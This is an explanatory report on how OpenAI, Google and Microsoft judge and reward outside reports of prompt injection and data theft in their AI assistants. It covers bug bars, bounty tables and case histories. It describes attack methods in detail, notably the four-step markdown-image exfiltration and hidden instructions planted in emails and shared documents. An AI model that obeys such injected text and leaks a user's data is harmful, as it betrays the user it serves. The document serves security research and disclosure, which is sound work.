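# How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft handle outside reports of prompt injection and data theft in AI assistants

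## How a report about an AI assistant becomes a verdict

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Many can also search the web, open documents, read a user's email and remember facts between conversations. Since 2023, security researchers outside the three companies have repeatedly shown that a stranger can turn those abilities against the user by planting instructions in a web page or message that the assistant later reads. The result is usually a leak of private data, and sometimes a false entry in the assistant's memory. Researchers who find such a flaw generally report it privately to the company that makes the assistant, which decides whether it is a vulnerability, a limitation of the technology or no fault at all.

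### Prompt injection

Most of these reports involve prompt injection, in which text makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph, perhaps in white type on a white background, that instructs the assistant to find the employee's password-reset emails and forward them to an outside address. The assistant's software combines the employee's request and the text of the emails into one long sequence and passes it to the model. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks which words came from the employee and which from the stranger. The model may summarise the stranger's message like any other, or it may follow the instructions in it.

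In a post on its own defences, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user typing into their own chat, while in an indirect one, the attacker inserts text into someone else's exchange with the assistant. That text can come from any source the assistant reads, such as a web page, a shared document or the output of another program.

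The terms for these attacks are not settled. The software developer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as commands. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that people now also use the term for users who trick a model into saying something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking and regards as a different problem. Microsoft groups the two together as "prompt attacks", and Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, a piece for the company's news site, describes the jailbreak as the direct type.

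Whether a report is labeled prompt injection or jailbreaking affects the verdict. A user who jailbreaks their own assistant to get a rude answer has harmed nobody else, while the employee in the email example has lost something to a third party through prompt injection. Vendors' policies reflect this difference. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 18% of the vendors addressed AI flaws. Among the policies that named such flaws, 71% included prompt injection in their scope and 27% included jailbreaking.

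### The lethal trifecta

An injection that succeeds need not cost the user anything. If the stranger's paragraph merely makes the assistant write its summary in verse, no data has gone anywhere. Willison's "lethal trifecta" names three conditions that together make theft possible:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

An email assistant meets the first two through a single inbox, which holds both the password-reset messages and the stranger's message. Whether the stranger gets any data then depends on whether the assistant can send it out. Microsoft describes four ways this can happen. The assistant can display an image whose web address contains the data, so that the user's browser sends the data when it fetches the image. It can print a link containing the data and wait for the user to click it. It can use a tool that writes to a public place.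 Or it can leak one bit at a time by doing or not doing something the attacker can observe.

Vendors mostly block the third condition, because customers want the assistant to read private data and outside content, and nobody has a dependable way to stop the injection itself. Microsoft sorts defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences, such as a filter that looks for hostile text or a standing instruction to the model to ignore commands in documents, lower the odds of a successful attack. Deterministic defences, such as a rule in ordinary software that refuses to load images from unknown sites, work whatever text the model produces. Willison is scornful of filters said to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can reword the message until one version gets through. Microsoft in effect accepts this point, saying that it designs its systems so that an injection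 can succeed without harming the customer.

Researchers who attack these products largely agree. In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes his work on Microsoft's Copilot products and says the channel that carries data out is the only part of the system where a limit can realistically be enforced. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by closing that channel.

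This kind of fix doesn't stop the injection itself. In 2023 Rehberger reported a leak through images in Microsoft's Bing Chat, and Microsoft fixed it. In the autumn of 2025 he noticed that Copilot could now display small web pages inside the chat, and found that these could send data out too.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An assistant can do damage without passing any private data to the attacker, for example by storing a false memory or sending a fraudulent message to the user's colleagues. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, considers the trifecta a helpful rule of thumb but not a complete defence, because attacks have worked with only two of the conditions present. The third condition is still useful to a vendor's triage team, because a report that shows data leaving the product points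 to something an engineer can close, while a report that shows only that the model followed an attacker's instructions does not. Microsoft says that it counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact.

### From submission to publication

Microsoft takes reports through the Researcher Portal of its Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), Google through its Bug Hunters site, and OpenAI through a programme on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Microsoft expects to receive a report privately before anyone publishes it, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* applies this principle to "content-related issues" as well as vulnerabilities. In its *Report an issue and submission guidelines*, Microsoft asks for the product, the steps to reproduce the problem, a working demonstration and an explanation of what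 an attacker could do with it.

The next step is triage, the first assessment of whether the report is valid, how serious it is and who must act. Microsoft says this takes up to two working days, in *What to expect when reporting vulnerabilities to Microsoft*. Google, which receives around 200 reports a week across its products, allows a few days for triage and up to two more weeks for an engineer to examine the report, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Many submissions are worthless, and *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source reward programme because invalid, AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers.

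Next an engineer tries to reproduce the attack, which Microsoft expects to take anything from a few days to two weeks. This is harder than usual with language models, because the same input can produce a different output on the next attempt. When OpenAI (2026) opened a second scheme, the Safety Bug Bounty, it required third-party prompt injections to work at least half the time. The product can also change after the researcher finds the attack. Rehberger showed that a file could make Microsoft's consumer Copilot leak its stored memories. When he retried the attack some months later, Copilot blocked the file. Microsoft told him it had reproduced the problem earlier but no longer could. He concluded that the company had probably added filters in the meantime.

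If the attack works, the vendor rates its severity. Microsoft sends cases it rates critical or important to its engineers and closes those it rates moderate or low. At Google, a panel of senior security staff meets weekly to rate reports. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, the panel starts from the most dangerous scenario it can think of, even one the reporter missed, and marks a flaw down if the attack needs extremely unlikely behaviour from the user. OpenAI starts with Bugcrowd's general rating table. Under its programme rules, OpenAI can change the rating at its sole discretion, but it promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one.

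Payment is a separate decision and can come well before the fix. Rehberger's timeline for the Copilot web-page flaw, which is his own account, gives a sense of the pace:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | Rehberger reports the flaw to MSRC |
| 18 October 2025 | MSRC opens a case |
| 12 November 2025 | MSRC confirms that it can reproduce the attack |
| 17 December 2025 | Microsoft awards a bounty |
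| 25 February 2026 | The fix is on its way to users |
| 5 March 2026 | Microsoft marks the case as fixed |

The whole process took 140 days. Reproduction took nearly four weeks, about twice Microsoft's upper estimate, and users remained exposed for eleven weeks after the company paid.

Publication comes last. Microsoft tells researchers they are free to discuss a flaw once it has released the fix and closed the case. OpenAI wants researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report. Google lets researchers ask for a report to appear on the Bug Hunters site, but only if its status is "Fixed".

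Some flaws also receive a CVE, a public identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Rehberger's is CVE-2026-24299. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers, and a software company can be the CNA for its own products, as Microsoft and OpenAI are. A CVE entry often includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula whose inputs include whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim must do something, and how much data the attack exposes.

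### Five outcomes

A report ends in one of five outcomes. The vendors use different names for them, and the names can be misleading.

The clearest verdict is a fix with a CVE, as in Rehberger's case. The CVE number, the date and usually the finder's name are public, so anyone can check them against the researcher's account.

A vendor may also fix the flaw without assigning a CVE. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run largely on the vendors' own computers, so users get a fix made there without doing anything, and the need for a public notice is less obvious. Microsoft's instructions to researchers mention an "Online Services Acknowledgment" as an alternative to a CVE. When there is no CVE, the researcher's write-up may be the only description of the flaw.

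Other reports go to a content or model safety team instead of through the security process. Google wants people to use the feedback button in the product to report concerns about its models' output. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the button also records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need for diagnosis. OpenAI has a separate form because, it says, such problems are not discrete bugs that an engineer can fix directly. However, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for some problems that fall short of a security vulnerability, and OpenAI says that its staff may reroute a report between the safety and security programmes in either direction.

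Vendors also close some reports as intended behaviour or as not applicable. Google uses the status "Won't fix" when the product works as Google meant it to, when the impact is so small that Google accepts the risk, and, despite the name, when Google had already found the flaw and is working on it. Microsoft closes low-severity and by-design cases as "Complete", and warns that this does not mean it has fixed anything. It marks reports that fall below its bar from the start as "Complete - NA".

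A vendor may act on a report without paying for it. When a report falls outside Google's rules but leads to a product change, Google credits the researchers on an "Honorable Mentions" board without paying them. Google typically pays only once for each underlying cause, so a second researcher who reaches the same flaw by another route may get nothing. OpenAI also treats public credit and bounty payment as separate matters in its policy on assigning CVEs. A refusal to pay is therefore poor evidence that a vendor thought the report was wrong.

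### Limits of the evidence

Vendors publish their rules, fixes and some totals, but they seldom explain particular decisions, and their correspondence with researchers is mostly private. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports by October 2025. Neither figure shows how many of those reports concerned prompt injection, or how many similar reports the companies rejected. Google's site accepts only reports of fixed bugs, so a rejected report becomes public only if the researcher publishes it elsewhere. The vendor's reply is then usually known only from the researcher's quotation.

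Most of the researchers who publish these reports work for companies that sell security products, and those companies benefit when a flaw sounds new and serious. Aim Labs, the research team of one such company, reported the Copilot flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and coined a term for that class of attack. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, accepted the finding but doubted the term, because he recognized the pattern from a dozen other products. The dates, CVE numbers and fixes in these accounts are fairly reliable because the vendor can contradict them, but descriptions of a flaw as new or serious deserve more caution.

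Disputed cases are also more likely to become public. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bug hunters complained of slow replies, limited feedback and arguments over severity. A researcher with a grievance has a reason to write a blog post that one who got a quick fix and a modest payment may lack. Security companies also like to advertise a CVE. Minor reports that a vendor quietly fixed or closed are probably the most under-represented, so nobody can work out from the published cases what share of reports each company rejects.

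## What the written rules count as a security vulnerability

The companies publish the rules they say they use to judge reports, though outsiders cannot count how many reports they reject. A severity classification rates how serious a flaw is, which determines whether engineers will work on it. A bounty's scope lists the flaws that earn money. Microsoft publishes both for its AI products. Google and OpenAI publish mainly bounty rules, so outsiders have to infer from the payments what those two companies consider serious.

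### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft (2023) first published severity ratings for AI flaws in August 2023, to supplement the ratings it already used for other software. It noted that the older ratings already covered many flaws in AI systems, such as direct theft of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

The company has revised this "bug bar" since. In the version that stood in mid-2026, Microsoft defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that make a model "generate unintended output resulting in a specific security impact". So an injection without a security impact falls outside the definition altogether, however completely the model obeyed. Microsoft then sorts injections by what the attacker can do:

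| What the attacker can do | Action needed from the victim | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None | Critical |
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | One or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output, and nothing else | Not specified | No severity; Microsoft assesses content issues separately |

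The words "another user" exclude people who attack their own session. Microsoft does not define "privileged actions" in the table, but the phrase presumably covers anything the victim's account may do that the attacker's may not, such as sending email in the victim's name. The rating is the same whether an attack takes one click or five.

Whether Microsoft rates a flaw Critical or Important makes little difference in practice, because it sends both to its engineers. Classing the flaw as a content issue makes a much bigger difference, because content issues get no severity rating. Microsoft only decides whether they are in scope for investigation, considering the depth of the model's response, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Its content categories include hate speech, self-harm and election integrity. The closest category for a manipulated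 summary is "Information Integrity", which covers false or misleading content that someone creates to deceive or manipulate "public understanding". A document that makes Copilot misreport one contract to one reader fits that category poorly.

Microsoft also says that extracting a service's system prompt, the standing instructions the vendor gives the model before any conversation, is not a vulnerability. Extracting another customer's input is a vulnerability, which Microsoft rates Important if the input is confidential and Low if it is general or public. In the table, Microsoft doesn't explain why it treats the two differently, but the difference fits the emphasis on customers' data, since the system prompt is Microsoft's own text.

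These ratings are guidelines. The Microsoft Security Response Center also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, and Microsoft may use its discretion to classify anything the table does not cover.

### What Microsoft pays for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* applies to the consumer versions of Copilot: the website, the mobile apps, the assistants in Windows and the Edge browser, and the versions on WhatsApp and Telegram. Awards run from $250 to $30,000, although Microsoft says it may pay more. The $30,000 figure is for older kinds of flaw, such as code injection, in which an attacker gets Microsoft's computers to run a program. Prompt injection belongs to a type that Microsoft calls "inference manipulation", where the awards are much lower:

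| Severity | Inference manipulation | Information disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $2,000 to $8,000 | $4,000 to $12,000 |
| Important | $1,250 to $4,000 | $2,000 to $6,000 |
| Moderate | $250 to $1,000 | $500 to $2,000 |

Report quality determines where an award falls within its range. A report that qualifies for two awards gets the higher one, so an injection that leaks data could earn up to $12,000 if Microsoft also counts the leak as information disclosure. Microsoft added Moderate awards in February 2025, but the bug bar has no Moderate rating for prompt injection. An injection could get that rating only if Microsoft lowered its severity, for instance because the attack was difficult.

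The programme's exclusions remove several kinds of report that the bug bar might seem to allow. The ones that matter most for AI assistants are:

- injections that affect nobody except the attacker;
- attempts to extract the system prompt;
- replies in which the model only pretends to run code;
- content issues;
- attacks that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user;
- flaws that someone has already reported or published;
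- patterns for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations".

The last two do not depend on how much harm an attack does. Read strictly, the clause on broad mitigations could exclude almost every prompt injection, because Microsoft is looking for general defences against the whole class. In December 2025 Rehberger received a bounty for a data leak from Copilot, which suggests that the company does not read the clause that way. Microsoft could still invoke it to refuse payment for a serious and genuine leak.

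Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot that companies buy, can read an employee's work email and files, so an attack on it could expose more data. Its dedicated bounty ran for only a month, from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and was for researchers taking part in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event. Microsoft paid only for Critical and Important flaws. It excluded flaws that it could deal with by changing its documentation, and flaws in badly designed agents that customers had built.

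Researchers who find a flaw in the business product at another time may still be paid under Microsoft's broader "In Scope By Default" policy. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the policy extends awards to "impactful" research outside the traditional programmes, including work on Microsoft's cloud services. It led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards in about a year. ITPro does not break those figures down by product.

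### GitHub and the change the user approved

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, has a separate bounty for its own coding assistant, also named Copilot. GitHub excludes some parts of the assistant from this bounty, such as the chat extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, and tells researchers to send reports about those parts directly to Microsoft.

A coding assistant constantly reads text by strangers, including bug reports, comments and the files in a repository, where a project's code is stored and shared. In its rules as of November 2026, GitHub acknowledges that such text can steer Copilot, even when people can't see it. GitHub does not reward reports that show only this, but an injection may be eligible if the researcher demonstrates a concrete security impact. It gives three examples: gaining permissions the attacker should not have, exposing data across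 customers or repositories, and performing an unauthorised action without the confirmation it normally requires.

GitHub's most distinctive rule is that "Copilot proposes; you decide." If Copilot describes a change to a project and the user accepts it, GitHub attributes the result to the user's decision, even when hostile text prompted the suggestion. To earn a reward, a researcher must show that the change took effect without the usual confirmation.

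GitHub's rule treats user action differently from Microsoft's bug bar, where an attack that needs several clicks can still be Important. The two can be partly reconciled, because someone who clicks a link in a summary has no way of seeing that it carries their email, while someone who accepts a change to their code has at least had the chance to read it. Without GitHub's rule, every bad suggestion that Copilot made after reading a hostile file would be a vulnerability. But hostile text that can shape a change may also shape Copilot's description of it, so the user may approve something other than what they read. GitHub makes no exception for misleading descriptions.

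GitHub's coding agent works on an assigned task in an isolated environment and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person then reviews. GitHub considers it normal for the text of a task to influence what the agent does inside the task's repository. A report is eligible if the agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside that repository, or if the agent's changes get into a protected part of the code without the required review.

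The rules for GitHub's MCP server are narrower. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI programs to outside tools and data. GitHub's server lets an AI program act on GitHub with the user's credentials, so the program can reach whatever the user can. GitHub says that the "read-only" label on a tool is advice to the AI program and that GitHub does not enforce it. A report is eligible only if the server returns data or performs an action that the user's credentials should not allow.

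On a literal reading, this excludes an attack that meets all three conditions of Willison's trifecta. Suppose a stranger's comment on a public project causes a developer's AI program to copy text from the developer's private repository into a public reply. The developer's credentials permit both steps, so the server has worked as it should. GitHub's general rule on exposing data across repositories seems to cover the attack, and it is unclear from the published text which rule would prevail.

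### Google's categories

Google (2023) published its first reward criteria for AI bugs in October 2023, as part of the voluntary commitments that it and other companies made at the White House that July. It added them to an existing programme for abuse. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* (March 2025 version) define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. One example is changing a business's rating on Google Maps by submitting large numbers of fake reviews that Google fails to detect. Google says it should often keep such features and add protections, whereas a security vulnerability needs a fix.

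That description fits prompt injection quite well, since an assistant that reads outside documents is working as intended. Under the abuse rules, Google accepted reports of injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or possessions. It also accepted reports of injections into tools whose responses directly determine decisions about people. Extracting the system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information, which was slightly more generous than Microsoft's rule. Jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session did not count.

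Google set rewards from $100 to $13,337 using a grid of impact and probability. Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim would notice. A flaw that scored low on both earned only public acknowledgment.

Google's results from this period are the closest thing to a rejection rate that any of the three companies has published. Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and that about one in six led a product team to make a change. It had paid out more than $50,000. Google adds that the proportion was similar across its wider reward programme. However, the one-in-six figure covers every kind of AI flaw, and the other reports could include duplicates as well as those Google thought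 were wrong.

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate programme, the AI Vulnerability Reward Program. A flaw counts as an AI issue only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The programme has eight categories, labelled S for security or A for abuse. The descriptions below follow two Briefly news digests, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. SecurityWeek reported the reward amounts for S1 and S2, and the other limits come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

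| Category | What the attack does | Highest base award |
|---|---|---|
| S1, rogue actions | Changes the victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| S2, sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| A1, phishing enablement | Plants a convincing, lasting fake page element on a Google site for other users to see | $5,000 |
| A2, model theft | Extracts a model's confidential parameters | $5,000 |
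| A3, context manipulation | Lastingly alters the victim's AI environment without significant action by the victim | $5,000 |
| A4, access control bypass | Takes data from resources that should be closed | Lower |
| A5, unauthorised product usage | Turns on features of Google's servers without authorisation | Lower |
| A6, cross-user denial of service | Lastingly stops the service from working for others | Lower |

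The amounts also depend on the product. Google's flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. Below it are a standard tier and a tier for other AI features. Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product. For data exfiltration, it pays up to $15,000 in both of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the lowest. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single award to $30,000.

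Data theft now has its own category, with the second-highest award. The 2023 criteria for prompt attacks mentioned changes to the victim's account and decisions about the victim, but a silent leak had to qualify under a general clause for other valid security or abuse issues. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* repeats two of Google's own examples: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account.

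Google's new programme still excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and direct prompt injections. Google separated it from the abuse programme, but a single panel now considers each report under both the security and the abuse tables and pays the highest amount available.

The main change Google announced in 2026, in *Expanding Transparency*, is that it will automatically publish on its Bug Hunters site any report submitted from 1 December 2026 that earns $10,000 or more. Google will wait until at least 30 days after the fix and 7 days after the reward, and researchers can remain anonymous. The announcement refers to the company's main reward programme and does not mention the AI programme by name. If Google includes AI reports, outsiders could check the most serious leaks, but the change would not cover reports that Google rejects.

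### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on Bugcrowd in April 2023, with rewards of $200 to $20,000. According to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, the company wanted help with its cloud systems, plugins and connections to other services, but excluded the language model itself. By mid-June it had accepted 50 vulnerabilities and paid an average of about $786 for each.

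Under OpenAI's rules, the content of prompts and responses is "strictly out of scope" unless it has an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the programme covers. TechTarget quoted the same exception when the programme opened. OpenAI's examples of excluded reports include jailbreaks, getting the model to write malicious code, and getting it to invent answers to secret questions. OpenAI also excludes reports of code run inside ChatGPT's isolated environment for running code, because it regards this as an intended feature.

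Prompt injection can qualify under the exception for a verifiable security impact. If a hostile web page makes ChatGPT send a user's conversation to a stranger, the researcher can show data leaving the service, but if the page makes ChatGPT repeat a falsehood, the researcher can show only the response. OpenAI's rules do not mention either case, and they have no equivalent of Microsoft's ratings for attacks that require a click and attacks that do not.

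OpenAI first dealt with these attacks at length in its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026. It covers third-party prompt injections that make a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the products in scope include the Atlas browser, the coding tool Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. DIGIT adds that OpenAI is looking for flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that give attackers unauthorised access to data or let them act under someone else's account.

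At its launch, the safety programme paid up to $7,500 for severe problems that a researcher could reproduce consistently and for which the report recommended clear remedies. The security programme pays far more. OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, when it had rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. In November 2026 it raised the amounts again, to a maximum of $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The ordinary award for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the service for developers can now reach $30,000 before bonuses, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

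Whether OpenAI handles a report under its security programme or its safety programme may greatly affect the payment. OpenAI tells researchers to use the security programme for flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions. An agent hijacked by prompt injection usually stays within the victim's permissions, which allow it to read the victim's email, so the safety programme seems the better fit. But leaking that email to a stranger is plainly a verifiable security impact, which would satisfy the security programme. OpenAI's staff decide, and their choice is hard to predict from the published rules.

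OpenAI may pay a large award even when an attack requires the victim to click. Clubic reports that in November 2026 the company illustrated its new amounts with a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account after one click. The payment would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. Taking over an account gives the attacker much more than one leaked email, so this example is weak evidence of what a one-click injection would earn.

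Neither public programme accepts ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safety test, but only in a private programme. That is several times the safety programme's highest award for an injection at launch. The amount reflects how dangerous the information the model might give out is, and OpenAI does not treat the jailbreak as a breach of anyone's account.

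### One shared document in three versions

Three versions of one attack help show how the rules differ. A stranger shares a document with a user, who asks an assistant to summarise it. The assistant can also read the user's email. Hidden text in the document contains instructions for the assistant, and the attack works reliably and is new to the vendor. In the first version, the summary leaves out a penalty clause in a contract. In the second, the assistant adds a link whose address contains the text of a private email, and the stranger receives the email if the user clicks. In the third, the email is sent to the stranger as soon as the summary appears.

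No vendor has ruled on this document. The table applies their published rules, assuming that the Microsoft product is the consumer version of Copilot and the Google product is one of its flagships.

| Vendor | Distorted summary | Email leaks after a click | Email leaks with no click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Content issue, with no severity and no bounty | Important; $1,250 to $6,000 | Critical; $2,000 to $12,000 |
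| Google | Outside the AI programme; the user can send feedback | Sensitive data exfiltration (S2); up to $15,000 before bonuses, and possibly less because of the click | Sensitive data exfiltration (S2); up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI | Outside the security programme; outside the safety programme unless the harm is plausible and material | Eligible as third-party prompt injection, or as a security flaw if OpenAI reroutes it | Eligible on the same terms; no separate published rating |

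The vendors agree most closely about distorted summaries, where the rules also look least satisfactory for users. Someone who signs a contract without knowing about a penalty clause may lose more than someone whose email a stranger has read. The vendors' position depends on how the harm happens. With a distorted summary, the attacker gains no data and no control over the account, and the user is harmed only by relying on a bad answer. An innocent document can also lead to a bad answer, and there is no channel for an engineer to close. OpenAI says it excludes model safety issues because they are not discrete bugs, and that reason applies especially strongly here.

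That argument weakens when software acts on the summary before anyone reads it. Suppose a company's software accepts or rejects job candidates according to the assistant's summaries of their applications. Google's abuse rules covered injections into tools that make decisions directly affecting people, so a distorted summary might well have qualified. Whether it fits any of the eight categories of 2025 is less clear, unless the decision also changes data in a victim's account. Microsoft could treat the software's action as a privileged one on another user's behalf, but a researcher would have to show that action, because a report containing only the false summary would remain a content issue.

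The vendors differ more on the version that requires a click. Microsoft lowers the rating by one step. Google reduces awards for attacks that depend on unusual behaviour, but clicking a link in a summary the user just requested is hardly unusual, so the reduction might be small or zero. OpenAI's published rules make no adjustment for the click itself. GitHub's principle about approved changes would not help a vendor here, because the user agreed to open a link, not to send anyone an email.

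The amounts in the table are less certain than the categories because Microsoft and OpenAI reserve sole discretion over awards, and Google's panel decides the final amount. The attack also has to be new, so a report of the no-click leak might earn nothing from any of the three if another researcher had already reported the same underlying flaw.

Which category applies can depend on how the assistant displays its answer. An assistant that shows images from any website can leak the email as soon as it displays the summary. If it shows only links, the attacker may have to wait for the user to click one.

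## Markdown-image exfiltration: when displaying a picture is a vulnerability

An assistant that displays pictures from any website can leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Johann Rehberger reported this flaw to Microsoft, OpenAI and Google in 2023. Microsoft fixed it in about ten weeks and Google in about four, while OpenAI at first decided not to fix it.

### How a picture's address carries data

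ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, links and pictures. In Markdown, a picture is a caption and a web address. To display the picture, the user's browser requests the file from whichever server the address names. The request includes the whole address, which can have extra text on the end. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request.

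An attack therefore takes four steps:

1. The attacker puts instructions in a web page or document that the assistant will read.
2. The model follows them and writes the address of a picture on the attacker's server, adding a summary of the user's conversation to the end.
3. The app displays the answer, and the browser requests the picture.
4. The attacker reads the summary in the server's log.

The user may see nothing odd. Roman Samoilenko, who found the flaw in ChatGPT independently, used a picture one pixel wide (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). The picture doesn't have to appear, because the data leaves with the request for it.

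Displaying a picture in a chat window can be a vulnerability because the assistant writes the picture's address during the conversation, after it has read the user's messages and perhaps their email, and a stranger may have dictated what goes into that address. The risk is easy to overlook because web pages and marketing emails load pictures from other companies' servers all the time, and people want a chat window to show charts and photographs. But a web developer usually writes a picture's address before the visitor arrives, so it can't contain anything the visitor has said.

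The danger also depends on what else the product can do. On 30 August 2023 Rehberger reported the picture leak in Generative AI Studio, a tool for developers in Google's cloud. The tool could not yet fetch outside content, so a victim had to paste in the hostile text. Google rated the flaw as high impact but low likelihood and fixed it. Rehberger agreed with that rating and put the severity at medium, according to *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

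Rehberger also found that the assistant in Google Colab, where people write and run code in shared notebooks, could leak data through the images it displayed. The assistant didn't yet read the notebook, so an attacker had no easy way to give it malicious instructions. He reported the flaw anyway, arguing that Google would eventually let the assistant read notebooks. According to Embrace The Red, Google fixed the flaw without paying him and later added that feature. Without the fix, the new feature would have made the leak easier to exploit.

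### Three replies in 2023

According to Rehberger's Embrace The Red post *Bing Chat*, he reported the leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and he showed that a comment or an advertisement on that page was enough to steal other information from it. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told him on 15 June that a fix was in place. In a later post he dates the fix to May, so Microsoft may have made it some weeks before telling him.

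As far as Rehberger could tell from outside, part of the fix was a Content Security Policy, a list that a website sends to the browser of the addresses from which it may load pictures and other material. Microsoft's list allowed a few of its own Bing addresses, which Bing Chat needed to show the pictures it made for users. The browser enforces the list whatever the model writes, so a hijacked model could still produce the attacker's address, but the browser would not load anything from it.

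Google already had such a list when Rehberger tested Bard, the assistant it later renamed Gemini. Bard had just gained access to users' Gmail and documents. The list accepted anything under two large Google domains, and Google let outsiders run small programs there, so Rehberger could put his own data collector at an approved address. He reported this on 19 September 2023. On 19 October he asked for an update because he wanted to show the attack at a conference, and Google told him it had fixed the flaw, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. The list had not changed and Bard still displayed pictures, so he guessed that Google had begun to filter addresses with data in them.

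OpenAI heard about the flaw on 9 April 2023, one day after Microsoft did. OpenAI had no bug bounty yet, so the discussion took place by email. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps* records the triage decision as "won't fix". SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports that OpenAI considered the behaviour a feature and did not plan to address it. OpenAI had not answered SecurityWeek's request for comment by publication, so its reasoning is known only second-hand.

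The decision is easier to understand in April 2023 than in the months that followed. At first, the attack mostly relied on users pasting hostile text into the chat. Samoilenko's version added the instructions to text that people copied from a website. OpenAI then let ChatGPT browse the web and use plugins, which connect it to other companies' services, and each addition gave strangers a new way to get instructions into a chat. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Rehberger argued that a fix would have been easy in April but was becoming harder because more plugins relied on ChatGPT displaying images from anywhere.

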